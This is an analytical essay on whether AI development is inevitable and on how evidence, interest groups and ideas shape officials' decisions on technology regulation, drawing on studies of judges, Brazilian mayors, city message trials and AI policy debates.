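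Historians and sociologists who study single inventions tend to reject determinism because they find competing plans, dead ends and changes of direction. Dafoe thinks their methods suit questions such as why the bicycle looks the way it does, but cannot explain long trends such as the rising speed of transport. Bertram proposed a similar mechanism in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, which discusses Marx's theory of history, but made the more cautious claim that a higher level of technology increases a society's chance of survival.

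The pressure to adopt a technology depends on the size of the advantage it gives. Suppose two rival countries have equally large economies. One bans a new technology and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other adopts it and grows by 5 per cent. The second economy will be twice the size of the first after 24 years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate or change course. If the technology raises growth to 30 per cent a year, the second economy will be twice the size of the first in just under three years.

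Barnett and colleagues expect AI to resemble the faster case. However, Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer affect military strength broadly but after a delay, partly because much of the effect comes through higher productivity elsewhere in the economy. If AI follows that pattern, a country that holds back for a few years may lose less than its military leaders fear.

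The advantage also has to be real, and governments have to believe in it. A government that thinks advanced AI would escape the control of whoever builds it has little reason to copy a rival that is building it, but a strong reason to make the rival stop. Competition spreads technologies that help their owners, so the belief that a technology would harm its owners can weaken the pressure to adopt it, at least among governments that share the belief.

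Drago's main complaint is that nothing could refute Barnett and colleagues, because they can dismiss any technology that people have successfully restrained by saying that its advantage was not decisive. For example, they accept that human cloning appears to be a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. That argument is reasonable, and it gives a criterion that somebody could apply to a new technology in advance. But once they set aside everything that has a substitute or is slow to bring an advantage, only a few cases remain, and not all of those support them. China kept the enormously valuable technique of making silk from spreading west for centuries, though secrets were easier to keep then.

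Dafoe's mechanism also depends on rivals who cannot agree to hold back together. From the 1630s Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out, and the country did not need to match European weapons until American warships arrived in 1853. The example supports Dafoe, but it also shows that the pressure to match rivals depends on political arrangements, which can change. For instance, if governments learned to inspect one another's laboratories, they could keep agreements that would fail today.

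Only a few countries build the most capable AI models, so an agreement about AI would not require humanity in general to become better at cooperating. This weakens the sceptic's objection that such changes take centuries while AI may transform the economy within decades. Whether those few countries could reach an agreement and keep it is an open political question that neither physics nor economics settles.

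### If the technology arrives five years later

Suppose it is certain that AI will one day do all office work. Without government intervention, one company would have such a system in 2030 and its closest rivals would follow in 2033. An agreement among the leading countries delays them all until 2035, when they release their systems together.

The first company no longer has a period in which it alone decides who may use the technology and at what price. If testers need four years to find a dangerous flaw in these systems, they find it before the release rather than in 2034, when half the world's offices rely on them. Suppose also that a country has 10 million office workers and 3 per cent of them retire each year. If young people see what is coming and choose other jobs, about 1.4 million fewer workers could be displaced in 2035 than in 2030.

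The delay has drawbacks too. If the system would quickly lead to a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, waiting five years means about 500,000 more deaths. The time is wasted if nobody uses it for testing, and the delay could make things worse if only the more careful countries keep to the agreement.

Barnett and colleagues want faster progress because they expect AI to produce medical cures and great wealth. That is a reason to hurry only if people's choices can affect how soon the technology arrives. Drago argues that anyone who thought a cause inevitable would not need to work for it, and points out that Mechanize is recruiting. This objection is unfair, because it makes sense to hasten a good thing that would happen anyway. Since it also makes sense to postpone a dangerous one, the case for speed has to rest on AI's benefits and risks, not on its inevitability.

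Some critics accept much of the determinist picture. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a technodeterminist but observes that water can stay frozen on a mountain for a very long time. He also thinks that all the countries that left the British Empire were going to become independent, but Canada's path was slow and peaceful, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. *Human agency at stake* argues that automation will certainly come, but that people can still decide who owns it, how fast it spreads and who benefits.

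Even some proposals to slow AI down assume that it will eventually replace most workers. In their summary of an interview recorded in July 2026, Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan for the United States and China to negotiate a slowdown that would spread power widely and keep the change reversible. Under this plan, only 8 per cent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

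Barnett and colleagues predict more specifically that AI that assists workers is only a stage on the way to AI that replaces them. In their example, a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect the same difference in almost every job, and therefore expect companies that build only assistants to lose to companies that build replacements.

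Drago denies that economics and physics settle the path of technology, and he cites renewable energy as a precedent. Governments and investors paid for solar power when it could not compete with coal, and it became cheaper as manufacturers made more of it. He thinks AI assistants could improve in the same way, because they have more potential customers than systems that replace whole jobs, and more customers means faster feedback. He adds that investors would have to act early, since people who have lost their jobs cannot buy tools to help them work.

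Solar power is a good example of people changing the order in which technologies become competitive, something Barnett and colleagues say people can barely do. It is less useful for predicting who will win in AI. A solar panel supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, so it only had to become cheaper. An assistant still needs a person's time, which has to be paid for however good the software becomes. Drago's assistants would probably need lasting legal support unless people continue to add something that machines cannot, or customers prefer to deal with people.

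Barnett and colleagues imply that such help would fail, because any country that protected human work would soon fall behind and have to give way. Their critics think a group of countries could protect it together, or at least choose how quickly it disappears. Barnett and colleagues would struggle to explain an agreement among the leading countries to keep people in most jobs if it still held twenty years after machines could do those jobs more cheaply. They could not explain it the way they explain the absence of human clones, because they expect the advantage from AI to be large and to come quickly.

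## How evidence and argument change the decisions of officials

Researchers cannot observe what a persuaded minister would have done if she had not heard the argument, so they compare many officials, some of whom hear an argument while others, partly by chance, hear it later or not at all. The best evidence of this kind comes from studies of American judges and Brazilian mayors. None of these studies concerns a dangerous technology, but they show that an argument can change officials' decisions, and in what circumstances.

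### An economics course for judges

From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to sitting judges in the United States. Its organiser, Henry Manne, belonged to the law-and-economics movement, whose members assess legal rules mainly by their economic efficiency. The course lasted two weeks, or three in the early years, when classes ran six days a week. Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson were among the lecturers, and the topics included supply and demand, property rights and regulation. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

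Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, tested whether the judges decided cases differently after the course. Federal judges suit this test because they hold office for life and the course gave them no new powers. The courts were growing more conservative anyway, so comparing attendees' decisions before and after the course would mislead. Judges who never attended are also a poor comparison group, because their decisions already differed from those of attendees and were changing at a different rate. Ash, Chen and Naidu therefore compared each attendee with judges on the same court who attended in a different year.

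The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could hold, so some had to wait for a later session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on when he applied. The party of the president who appointed him made no noticeable difference, although older judges tended to attend sooner.

Suppose judge A takes the course in 1980 and judge B, on the same court, takes it in 1984. Between 1979 and 1981, the share of A's votes that go against government agencies rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while B's rises from 45 to 49 per cent. The estimated effect is

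(60 − 40) − (49 − 45) = 16 percentage points.

Subtracting B's change from A's removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole court in those years, and comparing only changes removes any fixed difference between the judges. Courts assign most cases at random, so A is unlikely to have drawn an unusual set.

Ash and colleagues scored the judges' written opinions by how similar their vocabulary was to economic terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". They also counted votes against the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal labour agencies, which law-and-economics scholars had often criticised. The table gives their estimates for the appeals courts.

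| Effect of attending | Within six years of the course | All available years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language, full period | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.03 standard deviations |
| Economic language, before 1987 | 0.47 standard deviations | 0.47 standard deviations |
| Votes against agencies, full period | 15.7 points | 17.2 points |
| Votes against agencies, before 1987 | 16.5 points | 16.8 points |

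In the full period, the effect on language fades to almost nothing in the long run. Attendees stopped standing out because their colleagues in the comparison eventually took the course too, and economic vocabulary spread through the legal profession during the 1980s, so the fading does not have to mean that attendees forgot what they had learned. Before 1987, when the ideas were newer, the effect hardly faded. The effect on language also disappears when Ash and colleagues expand the comparison to include judges who never took the course, perhaps because those judges were learning economics elsewhere. The effect on votes remains after that change and does not fade.

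The change in judges' votes matters more than the change in their language, but there is also more reason to doubt that the course caused it. Future attendees were already voting against the agencies more and more often in the three years before they took the course. Some may have signed up because they were losing patience with regulators. When Ash and coauthors control for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, or for each judge's own trend over time, the earlier trend disappears and the effect of the course remains. They still concede that the course may have reinforced a change that had already begun.

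The result also depends on giving every judge equal weight in every year, and disappears when busier courts and years count for more. An appendix to the 2024 manuscript gives 87 per cent as the average share of votes against these agencies, so a rise of 16 points is hard to explain unless attendees began well below that average.

In the district courts, which sentence convicted defendants, judges who attended the course became about 6 percentage points more likely to impose a prison term. Their sentences also grew about 20 per cent longer, though that estimate is more sensitive to the method. The course spent little time on criminal law, but the movement behind it argued that severe penalties can make up for a low chance of being caught. The likelihood of a prison term rose by about 8 percentage points for non-drug crimes, while the increase for drug crimes was smaller and indistinguishable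 from zero. Ash and colleagues connect this with Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effects differ.

Ash and colleagues also suggest that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect on conservative votes in economic cases by the 40 per cent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the share could easily be zero or several times larger than a tenth.

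### What the donors bought

Corporations and business foundations, including Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer, paid for much of the course. The *Washington Post* observed in 1980 that some contributor almost always had a case before a federal judge somewhere. Manne recalled asking eleven corporations for $10,000 each in letters that stressed antitrust law. All eleven paid within a few weeks of one another.

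So the donors' interests help explain why the judges heard these ideas rather than others. But Ash and colleagues don't describe any donor pressing a judge to decide a particular case, and a donor could not remove a judge who ignored the lessons. In the terms used for the orchard drone, the ideas affected the rulings directly, and the donors' interests were an earlier cause.

The organisers paid for the judges' stay at a beach hotel and invited their families. Gratitude could explain votes that pleased business, but it is a poor explanation for harsher sentences. One attendee, Robert Carter, called himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

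It is less certain that the judges' incentives stayed the same. District judges who attended became more likely to be promoted to an appeals court, at least under Republican presidents. Republican-appointed attendees also became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Ambitious district judges might have noticed these patterns, which could have changed their incentives. This is less of a problem for the votes against agencies, because the judges who cast them already sat on appeals courts and could be promoted only to the Supreme Court.

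### Mayors and tax letters

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly chose which Brazilian officials received evidence. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, to which more than 80 per cent of the country's municipalities belong, and ran two experiments at its conferences.

The first involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors. Each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in his or her own municipality, and then had a chance to buy the result of a real study. The officials paid in lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, so they did want to know. Those who saw a result revised their estimates as follows:

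new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study's result.

In research by Hjort and colleagues, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then learned that a study had found 0.1 would lower that estimate to about 0.3. For comparison, an extra year of high school in Brazil is worth about 0.2. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than American ones. About 28 per cent did not change their estimates, although rounding in the questionnaire may have hidden small changes. The researchers found no sign that officials, on average, discounted results that contradicted their expectations.

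The second experiment tested whether evidence also changes policy. At a convention in Brasília in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite 937 others. The presenter explained what such letters look like and how much they had raised payment in earlier trials. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they were sending reminders.

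Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session. Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, because mayors who attend sessions may differ from those who stay away. Without the session, about 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. The share was roughly 4 percentage points higher in the invited group, and dividing that difference by 0.38 gives an effect of about 10 points for a mayor who attended. The standard error of that estimate is 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 21 points.

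Tax officials reported the same increase as the mayors, so the mayors were probably not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Beliefs about the letters also remained more accurate in municipalities whose mayors had attended. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

The mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and at the session they learned of a cheap way to get it. Their interests stayed the same, but a new belief changed how they pursued them, much as in Weber's image of ideas as switchmen. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they were inexpensive and not obviously politically sensitive. Few organised groups oppose a letter asking people to pay taxes they already owe, so the experiment shows little about how officials respond to evidence when a powerful group dislikes its implications.

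### Cities that ignored their own results

Even without such enemies, officials often fail to act on evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. City departments had run them with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve letters and emails. In one trial, a city sent some drivers with unpaid fines a simpler letter and checked whether more of them paid. The departments had helped design the new messages and had approved them, and the evidence came from their own residents. Two to six years later, they were using the tested wording in only 27 per cent of cases.

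The results of the trials made surprisingly little difference to which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement, and 25 per cent of those that had apparently made things worse. They adopted 38 per cent of the messages in the top third by effect size and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials this difference could be chance.

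A city's decision depended most on whether it had already been sending that kind of letter or email before the trial. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases where they had, and kept the message in 6 of 52 cases where it had been created for the trial. When they didn't keep a message created for the trial, they usually sent nothing. The difference in adoption is 55 percentage points, but the academics and practitioners surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had expected 11.

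The gap was just as large between trials within the same city, which counts against the explanation that better-run departments both send more letters and pay more attention to evidence. Online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, showed a similar pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues attributed most of the gap to inertia. Changing the words of an existing letter is easy, while sending a new one has to become part of someone's job. City employees who were asked what would help them adopt successful messages ranked support from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had persuaded more municipalities among those already sending taxpayers something.

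### Where persuasion was enough

The judges faced no such inertia. A judge has to vote on every appeal that reaches her, and she needs no new budget or staff to apply a new way of thinking to it. She also has the authority to act on that thinking. A district judge can do so alone, and a judge on an appeals panel of three needs only one colleague to agree. Brazilian mayors have wide control over local taxes, and sending reminders takes little more than deciding to.

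The judges faced opposition because every case has a losing side, and the agencies presumably lost some cases they would have won if the judges had not attended. But an agency cannot remove a judge or fund a rival's campaign. Whether opponents have power over the official therefore seems to matter more than whether the decision has opponents at all. The mayors' experiment cannot test this because, although mayors answer to voters, few people had a reason to oppose the letters.

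The officials also had a use for what they learned. The mayors needed money, and several judges said economics gave them a principled way to decide close cases. None of these studies tested an argument that required officials to give up something they valued.

Persuasion alone was therefore enough when officials could act on an idea through decisions they were already making or could easily make, and when nobody able to punish them objected. Acting on a belief that a technology is dangerous is usually harder, because restricting the technology may require a new law, the votes of other legislators and a willingness to upset firms that politicians need for jobs and donations. The judges' course also moved decisions in the direction its business donors would have liked, so it does not show that an equally good argument would have succeeded against those donors' interests. None of these studies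 varied the pressure from organised groups, so they cannot show whether ideas or groups have more influence. Other researchers have measured the influence of groups across hundreds of policies.

### Messages to legislators about AI

Most evidence about AI concerns steps before a decision, such as whether an official reads a message. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Some emails told a story about the effects of AI, some gave expert information, and a control version described only the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to further material, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

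Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control version, and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 50 offices in 1,000 had responded to the control email, 64 would have responded to the expert one. The ethical and competitive versions did equally well. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) points out the dilemma that the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

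This is good evidence that a short message can win a little attention for AI policy, but weak evidence that it can change laws, because a staff member who clicks on a link has not changed a legislator's mind, and the legislator would still have to persuade colleagues. Other studies come a little closer to measuring decisions. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues and group discussion affect legislators' positions. DellaVigna and colleagues list a 2022 experiment on AI training with 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan, which measured their support for AI in policy. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) planned to send policy briefs on AI to state legislators with scientific training and then track what they did in office. Unless it picked the recipients at random, it would struggle to separate the effect of the briefs from the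 legislators' existing interests.

Conditions have also changed since Schiff and Schiff sent their emails. According to the account reposted by The Living Library, they sent them in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had a public position on AI to defend. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff uses a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of AI laws to examine whether a subject that at first looked bipartisan will become more partisan. Axios reported in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) that by March 2026, super PACs that favour lighter regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who backed tougher rules. A legislator who acts on a convincing argument for regulation may now face such spending, a risk the judges and the mayors did not have.

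### Warnings of catastrophe and public concern

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of the risks. People who had read dramatic warnings remained very concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

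A warning can leave people's other worries intact and still fail to move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They expect messages about jobs, relationships and mental health to work better, and report support for this from a test with 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, which have a practical reason to find out which messages work but also have a campaign to promote.

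Neither study is about officials, and expressing worry about AI in a survey doesn't put pressure on anyone. A person's concern normally reaches a legislator only if she votes on it, complains about it or joins others who share it.

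## How ideas gain powerful supporters and change what groups want

People who think a technology is dangerous can rarely restrict it by persuading one official, so they either look for a group that already wants to restrict it or try to change what a group wants. Groups can promote the ideas that suit them and ignore the rest.

### A firm that comes to want regulation

Dani Rodrik argued in 2014 that theories of interest-group politics contain hidden assumptions about what the groups believe. To show where the assumptions are, he wrote out the problem that such theories give to a lobby, a ruler or any other political agent. The agent chooses its actions, a, to

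maximise U(αc, .) subject to φ(a, c; θ) ≤ 0 and α = g(a, c; θ).

In this model, c is total private consumption in the economy and α is the share the agent gets. U measures how well off the agent is, and the dot stands for anything else the agent cares about. φ describes how the economy works, g describes how political action turns into a share of the economy, and θ represents conditions outside the agent's control.

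Ideas can affect each part of this problem. Ideas about who one is affect U. For example, a seventeenth-century French noble might have wanted honour as much as wealth. Ideas about how the world works affect what the agent believes φ and g are. A greedy ruler will tax heavily if he thinks his subjects cannot avoid paying, and less heavily if he thinks they can. Ideas about what is possible affect which actions the agent considers at all.

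To see how a belief can reverse a firm's position, take a company that is worth 100 without regulation. With regulation it is worth 80, but has only a 2 per cent chance of an accident that ruins it and leaves it worth nothing. Its expected value under regulation is

0.98 × 80 = 78.4.

If p is the chance of ruin without regulation, the company's expected value without regulation is 100 × (1 − p). This falls below 78.4, its expected value with regulation, once p exceeds 21.6 per cent. Directors who put p at 5 per cent will oppose regulation, because 95 is more than 78.4. If their engineers then convince them that p is 25 per cent, they will support it, because the expected value without regulation falls to 75. The company changes its position because its directors' belief about φ has changed, while its money, its allies in parliament and its wish for profit have stayed the same.

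The company supports the law much less strongly than it opposed it. It would have paid up to 16.6 to stop the law, but will pay at most 3.4 to get it passed. A belief about risk may therefore affect the outcome more by removing an opponent than by gaining an ally.

The result also depends on who would suffer from an accident. If half of all accidents would ruin the company and the rest would harm only its neighbours, the company will want regulation only if it thinks the chance of an accident is above 43.2 per cent. A company that expected to bear none of the harm would never want regulation for this reason, unless its directors cared about the neighbours.

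A company that wants a law may still refuse to take the same precautions alone. Suppose taking them alone would lose it customers and leave it worth 60, again with a 2 per cent chance of ruin, for an expected value of 58.8. If the company puts p at 25 per cent, it prefers the law (78.4) to carrying on as it is (75), and carrying on to taking the precautions alone (58.8). It would do so alone only if it put p above 41.2 per cent.

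*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reports a related result from a model of companies that create general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. Appropriate safety standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation would, because the law commits each side to being safe. Weak standards for the specialists alone can backfire. The model shows that AI companies could gain from regulation, but not that any company has come to want it for this reason.

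### A policy that nobody had considered

Sometimes a group's aims and beliefs about danger stay the same, but somebody thinks of a policy it can accept. Rodrik's best example is Chinese farming. In the 1970s farmers had to deliver grain to the state at fixed prices. Freeing prices would have encouraged them to grow more, but the state would have lost revenue and city workers would have lost cheap food. From the late 1970s the government kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell anything extra at market prices. The farmers gained, and neither the state nor the city workers lost. Officials got the idea from farmers who were already selling grain illegally.

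China's leaders refused such reforms while Mao was alive, although the Communist Party later benefited from them. Rodrik attributes the change to ideas rather than power, but Mao's death also changed who held power. His other example, South Korea, is weaker still. Park Chung-Hee took power in 1961 and jailed the country's leading businessmen, who then promised to make investments. They prospered from those investments, but they were hardly free to refuse. Both cases are good evidence that a group can be wrong about what would benefit it, but they do little to show that a better idea can win while the same people remain in charge.

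The same approach could work for a dangerous technology. A government that wanted to ban the orchard drone's spray might offer to buy the maker's unsold stock. The maker could then drop its opposition even if it still rejected the claims about lung disease.

### When groups cannot tell where their interests lie

In a severe crisis, people may have no sensible way to estimate how likely any outcome is. In *Great Transformations*, Blyth (2002) examines the 1930s and the 1970s, when governments rebuilt their economic institutions. He argues that groups in such periods cannot work out their interests from their circumstances alone, so they need an idea of what has gone wrong before they know what to ask for.

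An employer in the 1930s whose sales have collapsed gains from cutting wages if the problem is that wages are too high. But if the problem is that people have too little to spend, he may gain from a policy that raises wages everywhere, including in his own factory. Employers and unions who accept the second explanation can support the same programme, even if they were enemies a year earlier.

A crisis does not determine which explanation people accept. Rodrik notes that the Depression led to the New Deal in the United States, fascism in some European countries and socialism in others, and that few people changed their basic views on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But countries may have taken different paths in the 1930s because unions, landowners and armies were stronger in some than in others. Blyth's comparison of the United States and Sweden does not rule this out, because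 the two countries differed in many ways besides the ideas people held.

When nobody knows what caused a crisis, groups that can afford to advertise their explanation have an advantage. In Blyth's account of the 1970s, business groups paid for research and publicity that blamed the crisis on government intervention.

A new technology can create the same kind of uncertainty as an economic crisis. An association of radiologists may not know whether software that reads scans will raise its members' pay or replace them. A persuasive early forecast could determine whether the association campaigns for or against the software.

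### Road maps, focal points and institutions

In *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane described three ways ideas can affect policy. One is as a road map, which people use to predict what each course of action will lead to. Examples include the directors' estimate of p and the images of the world in Weber's remark about switchmen, which Goldstein and Keohane quote.

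An idea can also work as a focal point when any of several agreements would be better for everyone than none. Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast give an example in the same book. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing less alcohol than German law required. The ruling suggested a general principle, that each member country should normally admit goods that another allows. Governments that wanted a single market could have chosen other principles, but the ruling had already made this one prominent.

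An idea can survive in institutions after people stop believing it. Goldstein found that American trade law kept protectionist provisions from an earlier period after free trade became official policy. Similarly, if a parliament sets up a drone inspectorate out of fear, the inspectorate may continue for decades after the fear has passed.

Goldstein and Keohane began from the assumption that interests and power explain policy, and asked researchers to show that an idea explained something more. This is hardest to show when an idea serves as a focal point. The most influential countries may choose whichever principle suits them, and it will then look prominent because they chose it.

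### Experts and coalitions

The political scientist Peter Haas argued that officials facing a technical problem turn for advice to an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims. He studied the Mediterranean clean-up that began in the 1970s and found that governments did more about pollution after marine scientists and ecologists gained influence inside their ministries. Algeria at first saw pollution control as a threat to its industrial growth but later supported it. This change is better evidence of the experts' influence than support from a government that was keen from the start, which might have hired ecologists anyway.

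The experts Haas describes have a direct effect if they only advise officials, but they become an interest group themselves if they organise to press for a treaty.

Paul Sabatier treated experts as members of political coalitions. His advocacy coalition framework, which he published in 1988 and developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, describes officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share basic beliefs about a policy and work together for a decade or more. They may change their minds about details, such as the safe dose of a pesticide, but seldom about whether the state should restrict farming to protect health. Basic policy therefore rarely changes without an outside shock, such as an election or a recession. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected groups that promote a cause to be less flexible in their stated positions than groups that protect their members' income.

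Each of these accounts implies something that a researcher could look for.

| Account | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Road map | A group changes its position soon after it changes its beliefs about consequences | The group accepts the new belief and keeps its old position |
| Focal point | Groups that want some agreement settle on the most prominent idea | They settle on whatever suits the strongest party |
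| Institution | A policy continues after support for the idea behind it fades | The policy ends as soon as its supporters lose power |
| Epistemic community | Governments change course after giving the experts posts | Governments hire only experts who agree with existing policy |
| Advocacy coalition | Alliances last at least a decade and survive changes in members' material stakes | Members change sides whenever their material stakes change |

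Haas's account is hard to apply to AI because the experts disagree. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three camps. One warns of human extinction and wants strict international control, another wants faster development and treats regulation as the enemy, and a third emphasises present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. These camps share neither causal beliefs nor policy aims, so they do not form a single epistemic community. They look more like rival coalitions, though it is too early to know whether they will last as long as Sabatier would expect.

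Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that each camp treats AI's future as settled and so narrows the range of policies that people consider. They analysed one text from each camp, but two of the three fit this claim badly because their demands make sense only if people can change the outcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which represents the first camp, calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which represents the third, wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems.

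### Groups that choose their ideas

Interest groups also select ideas. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of this in 1983, using the example of laws that banned shops in the American South from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. A politician could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public and quietly accept the bootleggers' help. Yandle expected lasting regulation to have both kinds of supporter.

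The bootleggers' influence may be easiest to see in the details of a rule. In the 1970s, American power stations could cut their sulphur emissions cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the East joined environmentalists in supporting a rule that made new power stations remove a percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned. New stations then needed expensive equipment called scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal, so western coal lost much of its advantage. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's account of the episode, argued that a cheaper rule could have produced cleaner air. The eastern producers' interests help explain why a rule prompted partly by concern about pollution took this form.

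Even a rich group has to give the public a reason for what it wants. Rodrik accepts that American banks pushed for the policies that led to the 2008 crisis, but argues that the banks would have had much less success if fewer people had believed finance could regulate itself. If he is right, "bootleggers" (groups that profit from a policy) will struggle without "Baptists" (groups that support it on moral grounds), and may try to create them.

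*The Political Economy of Ideas* (Rodrik and Mukand, 2018) models politicians who look for messages that change either how people think the world works or which group they feel they belong to. *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities* (Ash, Mukand and Rodrik, 2021) applies this to a rich candidate who needs a poorer voter's support. Suppose she expects his tax policy to cost her $500 a year, and would give up $300 a year to be governed by someone of her own religion. He loses her vote if he only reminds her that they share a religion, or if he only persuades her that the policy will cost $250. If he does both, he wins her vote, because the $300 she would give up is more than the $250 she now expects to lose.

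Ash, Mukand and Rodrik tested the theory on 60,000 televised political advertisements from 2000 to 2018. In the areas hit hardest by competition from Chinese imports, Republicans advertised more about moral issues such as abortion and gay marriage. Advertisements that combined moral issues with taxes and deficits also became more common. The change came after the job losses, and polls suggest that politicians were not simply following changes in voters' priorities. This is fairly good evidence that economic conditions affect which ideas politicians promote, but it does not show that the advertisements changed anyone's vote. In a later version with the same title, Ash, Mukand and Rodrik (2024) describe the reinforcement between the two kinds of message as only "potential".

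One argument against AI regulation appeals to national loyalty by claiming that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice." Companies and governments both make the claim, companies having reason to like it because they would avoid the cost of compliance, and governments because they hope for a military advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that giving up oversight would make countries less secure. If so, governments are wrong about their interests, though companies may be right about theirs.

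A group cannot always control an idea after spreading it. In Rodrik and Mukand's model, ideas can "bite" the interests that promoted them. For instance, a company might tell investors that its product will transform civilisation, then find that officials believe the claim and want to require a licence for the product.

### Safety as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies can use safety and privacy measures to reduce the burden of the law. They use Wu's (2003) distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. One of their examples of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard shared encrypted data to learn whether people who had seen an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption kept each company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. Laws on personal data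 might then not apply, even though Google had learned something valuable about its users.

Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law concerns evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do. Several companies have voluntary policies that promise stronger safeguards once evaluations show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. The companies describe evaluations as rigorous in these policies, but when governments propose binding rules, some of the same companies stress that the science is immature. In a 2024 letter about a Californian bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called its "nascency" a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that companies can use both claims to keep regulation voluntary, by presenting evaluations as reliable enough to make a law unnecessary but too immature to base one on.

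A test may be good enough for a policy that a company can revise next month, but too crude for a statute that takes years to amend. Still, this argument is convenient for companies, and a company could use it indefinitely if it never said how good the tests would have to become before being written into law.

Companies also pay for some of the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers who work on evaluations. Yew and Judge compare this with American meat producers, who funded research that concluded proposed rules would cost the industry more than $1 billion over five years.

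Funding can mislead officials without anyone lying. Suppose ten economists honestly estimate the cost of a rule, and their answers range from $200 million to $1.1 billion. If the industry publicises only the highest estimate, officials will think the cost is higher than most of the economists estimated. A grant to develop better tests is less suspicious than a study of what a rule would cost, because the funder does not know what the tests will show. But the grants may still encourage researchers to study tests instead of something the companies would like less, such as legal liability.

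Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures are ineffective or establish that the companies' arguments changed any law. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, and the final law exempted some of it. But legislators might have done so without Google's request.

### Telling a changed interest from a convenient argument

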